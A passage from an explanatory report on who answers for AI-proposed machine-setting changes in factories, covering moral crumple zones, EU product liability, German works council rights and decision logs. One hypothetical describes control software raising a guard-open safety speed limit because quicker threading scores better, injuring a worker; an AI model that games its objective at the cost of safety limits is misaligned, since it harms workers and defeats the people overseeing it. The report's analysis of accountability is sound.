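The Ordinance is more specific about industrial robots, for which it regulates "teaching", including setting or changing the order, position or speed of the arm's movements. Workers who do this within the robot's reach need special training, and the employer must set rules for the arm's speed during the work and for restarting after a fault (Articles 36 and 150-3). These provisions are written as if a person does the teaching. When an AI agent changes the arm's speed from a server, nobody is teaching within the robot's reach, so the training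 requirement doesn't appear to apply. The employer still has to protect workers from the moving arm.

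## Who answers for a machine-proposed change that goes wrong?

After an injury or a scrapped batch, people ask who is responsible, but that question mixes together four separate ones: who can explain why the setting changed, who has to correct it and find out what else it affected, who pays for the harm, and who, if anyone, faces discipline or prosecution.

Different people can answer for different parts of the same error. Suppose an operator accepts a wrong gauge offset proposed by the software. Only the supplier's engineers can explain how the model arrived at the offset. A maintenance technician corrects it with a steel block, quality staff trace the strip already shipped, and the plant compensates the customer. The operator gets a written warning because the log shows that they accepted the change.

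### The moral crumple zone

When a highly automated system fails, the blame may fall on the nearest human operator, who had only limited control over it, while the technology's reputation stays intact. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this operator to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The control-room operators shut off emergency pumps that were supplying cooling water, which made the accident much worse. But no indicator directly showed them the water level they needed to know. They had to infer it from a tank that stayed full, which misled them. Less than two weeks later, a newspaper headline blamed the accident primarily on human error.

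Another case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. Elish argues that certification rules made it easy to blame the pilots. Under those rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so when the handover goes wrong, only the pilot can be counted as having failed. Software that "requires the operator to verify every change" makes it easy to blame the operator in the same way. However bad a proposed change is, the supplier can point out that the operator had a chance to reject it.

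Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. The blame fell on its software and manufacturer. The technicians had almost no way of knowing that the machine had malfunctioned, and the harm emerged slowly, so investigators had already found the cause when the press began covering it.

She chose these cases to illustrate the idea, so they show that the pattern exists but not how common it is. She writes about public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, not about legal liability.

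The operator who approves sixty proposals a shift partly fits the description. With the figures used earlier, even a conscientious operator misses about 66 bad proposals in a year of 220 shifts, and the log records all of those changes under the operator's name. The operator had a fair chance of noticing some of them, such as a speed change in the wrong direction. There was no chance of catching a bad gauge offset without a steel block, so in that case the approval button serves only to record a name. Slow discovery protected the Therac-25 technicians, but it does not protect this operator, because the log still holds the name when a customer complains weeks later.

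A single miss is weak evidence of carelessness. Suppose one operator in ten is careless and catches only 10% of bad proposals, while the others catch 50%. After one miss, the probability that the operator is careless rises from 10% to

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.5) ≈ 17%

so the odds are still five to one that the plant would be punishing a careful person.

Sending the operator only the six riskiest proposals helps here too, because the operator then approves about 11 bad changes a year instead of 66. About 26 other bad changes go through without review, and the people who approved the rules for choosing the six have to answer for those.

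### Has it happened in a factory?

Elish's cases come from nuclear power, aviation, medicine and self-driving cars. The accounts of factory AI cited in earlier sections include no injury or recall traced to a setting that an AI changed. The closest case is a simulation at the research institute RISE in which a drifting sensor ruined timber.

This is weak evidence that factories are safe from such accidents. Most of the accounts come from suppliers and plant owners, and they are no substitute for a systematic search of accident and recall records. Even a search might miss cases, because a recall notice may include the defect, such as a hose wall that is too thin, but not who or what chose the setting. If the plant stored only the final value, its own investigators couldn't determine who or what chose it either.

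### The case for a named approver

The opposing view is that naming a responsible person keeps people careful. People tend to check a decision more closely when they will have to defend it, and if nobody is named, everyone can assume that somebody else has checked. *AI Agents On the Machine Shop Floor* (Panchal, 2026), a supplier's article, recommends that qualified staff keep control of accepting parts, deciding what to do with faulty ones, and signing off.

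For decades, aviation has held a named person responsible. A US rule makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and the final authority over its operation, and Elish reports that courts have consistently upheld it. Flying has become much safer over the same period. She credits highly automated systems with a good deal of that improvement, so the record doesn't show that the rule caused it, but the rule evidently didn't prevent it. She also accepts that holding people accountable is reasonable, since a machine can't answer to society in the same way.

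Both views can be right, depending on what the approver is able to do. For the extrusion line, a fair arrangement would need at least the following:

- **Authority.** The operator can refuse a change, hold a setting or stop the line without asking anyone, and suffers no penalty if the refusal turns out to have cost production.
- **Time.** A routine speed change might need two minutes, and an offset ten, because someone has to fetch the steel block. If nobody answers, the old value stays.
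- **Information.** The operator sees the evidence for the change and, for anything that affects the gauge, has a measurement that doesn't come from the gauge.

A plant that is considering disciplining the person who approved a change can check whether it met these conditions. It could mix the disputed proposal with twenty others and have several of the person's colleagues review them on the same screen, with the same amount of time. If most of the colleagues also accept the disputed proposal, the fault lies in how the plant set up the approval.

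The process engineer who approves a range is a much better candidate for personal responsibility than the operator. The engineer has days instead of minutes to decide, can order a trial, and makes perhaps a dozen such decisions a year.

### Who pays for an injury?

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) sets the compensation rules for products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives the same date as the deadline for national laws. Its 1985 predecessor still governs older products, so if a plant installs new control software on a ten-year-old extruder, the new rules apply to the software and the old ones to the extruder.

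Under the directive, an injured worker has to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them, but not that anyone was at fault. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

Software counts as a product, whether it runs on a controller beside the line or in the cloud, and its developer counts as the manufacturer. Free open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside any commercial activity, but a machine builder who includes it in a product is liable for its defects. A company that develops a product for its own use is also a manufacturer, so a plant whose engineers write their own width controller could count as a manufacturer.

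When courts judge whether a product is defective, they must consider its ability to keep learning after the sale. The directive's preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm that behaviour causes.

Manufacturers can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the sale. This defence fails if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control. Being able to supply updates counts as control, so a supplier that can send a new policy to the haul-off is still liable for that policy years later. The defence is more likely to succeed if the plant retrains the model itself and the supplier cannot update it.

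The directive also makes it harder for manufacturers to shift blame onto the operator. According to its preamble, warnings cannot make a defective product safe, and manufacturers should expect foreseeable misuse, including mistakes machine users make when they lose concentration. Telling operators in the manual to check every proposal is therefore a poor defence.

Liability also depends on who is hurt. If an operator approves a dangerous speed and a colleague is injured, the operator's mistake does not reduce what the manufacturer of a defective product owes the colleague. If the operator is injured, a court may reduce the compensation because of the operator's own fault. A contract between the plant and its supplier can't limit what either owes to an injured person under the directive.

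Proving a defect in a neural network would be nearly impossible for most workers, so the directive eases the task in three ways:

1. A claimant with a plausible case can get a court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant refuses, the court must presume that the product is defective.
2. The court must presume the same if the product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage. A machine that lacks a legally required log would be an example.
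3. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult despite disclosure, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The preamble mentions machine learning as a source of such complexity.

The defendant can still rebut any of these presumptions. The disclosure rule applies between the claimant and the defendant, but the plant, which often holds the most useful log, may not be a party to the case. Whether the worker can then get evidence from the plant depends on national law.

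In many countries, work-injury insurance pays first and limits claims against the employer. The directive lets an insurer that has taken over the worker's claim pursue the manufacturer, which may then have to pay even if the worker never sues.

### What the directive leaves out

Only individuals, not companies, can claim compensation under the directive. It does not cover property used exclusively for professional purposes, the defective product itself, or purely financial losses such as missed orders. Liability for a scrapped batch of window seal is therefore a matter of contract.

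A customer who receives narrow strip will normally claim against the plant under the supply contract, whether a person or software chose the offset. Whether the plant can recover the money depends on its contract with the software supplier. Suppose the strip sells for 2 euros a metre and the supplier's liability is capped at its annual fee of 50,000 euros. One night's production of 4,800 metres is worth 9,600 euros, well below the cap. But the 300 kilometres made in three weeks with a wrong offset are worth 600,000 euros, and the plant would bear at least 550,000 euros of the loss.

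A contract between a plant and its AI supplier should state who pays when an operator approves a bad proposal. If approval shifts the whole cost to the plant, the supplier has little reason to make its proposals easy to check. The plant could instead agree to bear the cost only when its operator had the measurements needed to detect the error.

The brake hose mentioned earlier is different, because a defect in it can injure a driver. If that happens, the plant is liable as the manufacturer of a defective component, even if it was not at fault. The car maker is liable too, and the driver can claim the full amount from either. Since the width software is not part of the hose, the plant would probably have to rely on its contract to recover anything from the software supplier.

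Claims under the directive generally expire ten years after the product goes on the market, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear. The Machinery Regulation requires some machines to keep data on safety decisions for only one year. A plant that makes brake hose should keep its own records of setting changes for much longer.

### What employees can negotiate

Germany's Works Constitution Act, which the Federal Ministry of Justice publishes in English, gives employees a say before anything goes wrong. A works council elected by the staff has a right of co-determination over technical devices "designed to monitor" employees' behaviour or performance (section 87(1), no. 6), so the employer needs the council's agreement to introduce one. If they can't agree, a conciliation committee decides, with equal numbers from each side and an independent chair.

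The Federal Labour Court reads the rule broadly. According to the law firm Noerr's *Can the works council act as an employer?*, the rule covers any equipment suitable for monitoring. It would almost certainly cover an override log that names operators, even if only process engineers read the log.

Section 90 gives the council a weaker right. The employer must inform it in good time of plans for technical plant and working procedures, including the use of AI, and consult it on how they will affect people's work. The council can object to the plans but cannot veto them under this section. It can call in an expert to assess the AI, and it shares in decisions about training if the change leaves employees without the skills they need. If a new way of working imposes a special burden that obviously contradicts the findings of ergonomics, the council can demand a remedy under section 91. Eight hours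 of continuous approvals might meet that test, although "obviously" is a strict requirement.

Covington's *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026), another law firm's overview, warns that if an employer ignores these rights and introduces an AI system without the required agreement, a court may suspend the system. The court may also find that employees did not have to follow instructions based on it, which would make it difficult to discipline an operator for overriding the system.

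An agreement between the council and the employer binds the employer directly, unlike a manager's promise not to blame anyone. For the extrusion line, it could cap the number of proposals an operator has to review each hour, protect operators who refuse a change in good faith, and bar the employer from using the override log for discipline except after deliberate damage.

These rights may soon become narrower. On 2 July 2026 Germany's governing coalition announced plans to make it simpler and faster to introduce software, updates and AI-related equipment. *Betriebliche Mitbestimmung modernisieren*, from the textile employers' association Südwesttextil, proposes that section 87(1), no. 6 should apply only if the employer actually uses the equipment for monitoring, and to more than a trivial extent. The council would then have no say over an engineering log under that rule until the plant began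 using it to judge people, and by then the log might hold years of entries. Employers also want to be able to make provisional decisions alone in urgent cases, according to dpa-AFX's *Arbeitgeber* (2026). The metalworkers' union IG Metall has rejected the employers' proposals to restrict works councils' rights (dpa-AFX, *IG Metall*, 2026).

Only about a third of German private-sector employees have a works council, and only 7% of establishments have one, according to a study cited in the dpa-AFX report on the employers' demands. Where there is no works council, the employer must still consult employees directly on measures that might affect their health and safety.

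### One injury, four ways

Suppose a plant has ignored the advice to prevent the software from changing the guard-open speed limit. The safe maximum is 1 metre a minute, but the software scores better when threading is quicker, and threading is quicker at 3. The limit is raised to 3, and a worker's hand gets caught in the puller.

**Advice accepted.** The software proposes 3, and the operator accepts. The operator has to explain why they accepted it, but the plant has the harder task of explaining why anyone on the shift could approve a safety limit. On a machine covered by the Machinery Regulation, the control system should have blocked the value no matter who chose it. Its failure to do so would breach the regulation and allow a court to presume a defect, so the manufacturer is likely to pay in the end.

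The operator distrusts the proposal and changes it to 2, which is still too fast. The log now contains the operator's number, although the edit made the machine less dangerous than the software's proposal would have. The manufacturer's position hardly changes, because the machine should have blocked 2 as well.

Suppose a machine left the factory with a permitted range of up to 3, and the software raises the limit automatically. Nobody on the shift chose the change, so the manufacturer has to explain the range. Someone may still ask why the operator did not notice, which is a clear example of a "moral crumple zone", where a person is blamed for a failure they had little control over.

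**Limits widened by an engineer.** A process engineer raised the upper end of the range from 1 to 3 without consulting the safety engineer. If the machine let any engineer do this, its design was probably defective. If the engineer defeated a locked limit, the manufacturer can argue that the defect arose later and outside its control, and the plant may have taken on the manufacturer's duties by modifying the machine. The engineer had time and authority, so disciplining them would be easier to justify here than in the other cases.

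The employer must answer to the workplace-safety authorities in all four variants. Whether a prosecutor also pursues an individual depends on national law and the facts. Product liability law does not affect that decision.

### One scrapped batch, four ways

In the earlier example, the soft sensor recommends an offset of +0.20 mm when the correct offset is zero. The line makes a batch of 4,800 metres that night, with the same scatter as before.

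| Variant | Offset applied | Strip below 19.80 mm | Who has the most to explain | What the record must show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice accepted | +0.20 mm | 2,400 m | The supplier for the proposal, the plant for not requiring a steel-block reading | The screen as the operator saw it, the time available, any measurement taken |
| Advice edited | +0.10 mm | About 300 m | The same, and the operator for the value chosen | Both values and the reason for the edit |
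| Applied automatically, within a limit of 0.20 mm | +0.20 mm | 2,400 m | Whoever let the software change the offset alone | The model version, its input readings, the limit in force and who approved it |
| Limit widened from 0.05 to 0.20 mm | +0.20 mm | 2,400 m, instead of about 60 m | The engineer who widened the limit and those who agreed | Old and new limits, the evidence, the signatures, every later change that needed the extra room |

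The plant owes the customer good strip in every variant, but the strength of its claim against the supplier varies. An operator who edits the offset saves about 2,100 metres of strip but weakens that claim, because the supplier can argue that the plant did not follow the recommendation. When changes are automatic, the supplier can point out that the plant set the limit. A contract that penalises the plant for edits would discourage operators from making useful ones.

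In the last row, the old limit would have held the offset to 0.05 mm and the loss to about 60 metres. Investigators can work this out only if the plant kept a record of the old limit.

### The decision record

Manufacturing Today wants manufacturers to keep records of what a system knew when it acted. An entry that reads "Offset +0.20, approved by operator, 02:14" doesn't come close. It is enough to blame someone, but not enough to explain or correct the mistake. A fuller record for each change would include:

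- the old, proposed and applied values, and the last value that a person approved
- the readings the software used, with the time of the gauge's last check against the steel block
- the version of the model and the limits in force, with the names of those who approved them
- what the screen displayed, how long the operator had, and how many other requests were waiting
- what the operator did, any measurement taken, and the reason given
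- what happened to the product afterwards, and when the setting changed again

A record of what was on the screen and which requests were waiting protects the operator, since it shows whether a careful person could have caught the mistake. The plant should also record the proposals that operators rejected, so that investigators don't see only the operators' failures.

The records are cheap to store. Sixty proposals a shift, with three shifts a day, come to 65,700 a year. At 20 kilobytes each, ten years of records would take up about 13 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick.

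The same record can show how each operator performs, so privacy takes more thought. The plant could replace each name with a code and store the key separately, since engineers can improve the software without knowing who was on shift. The plant and the works council could agree to use the key only after an injury or a serious loss, with a representative of each present.
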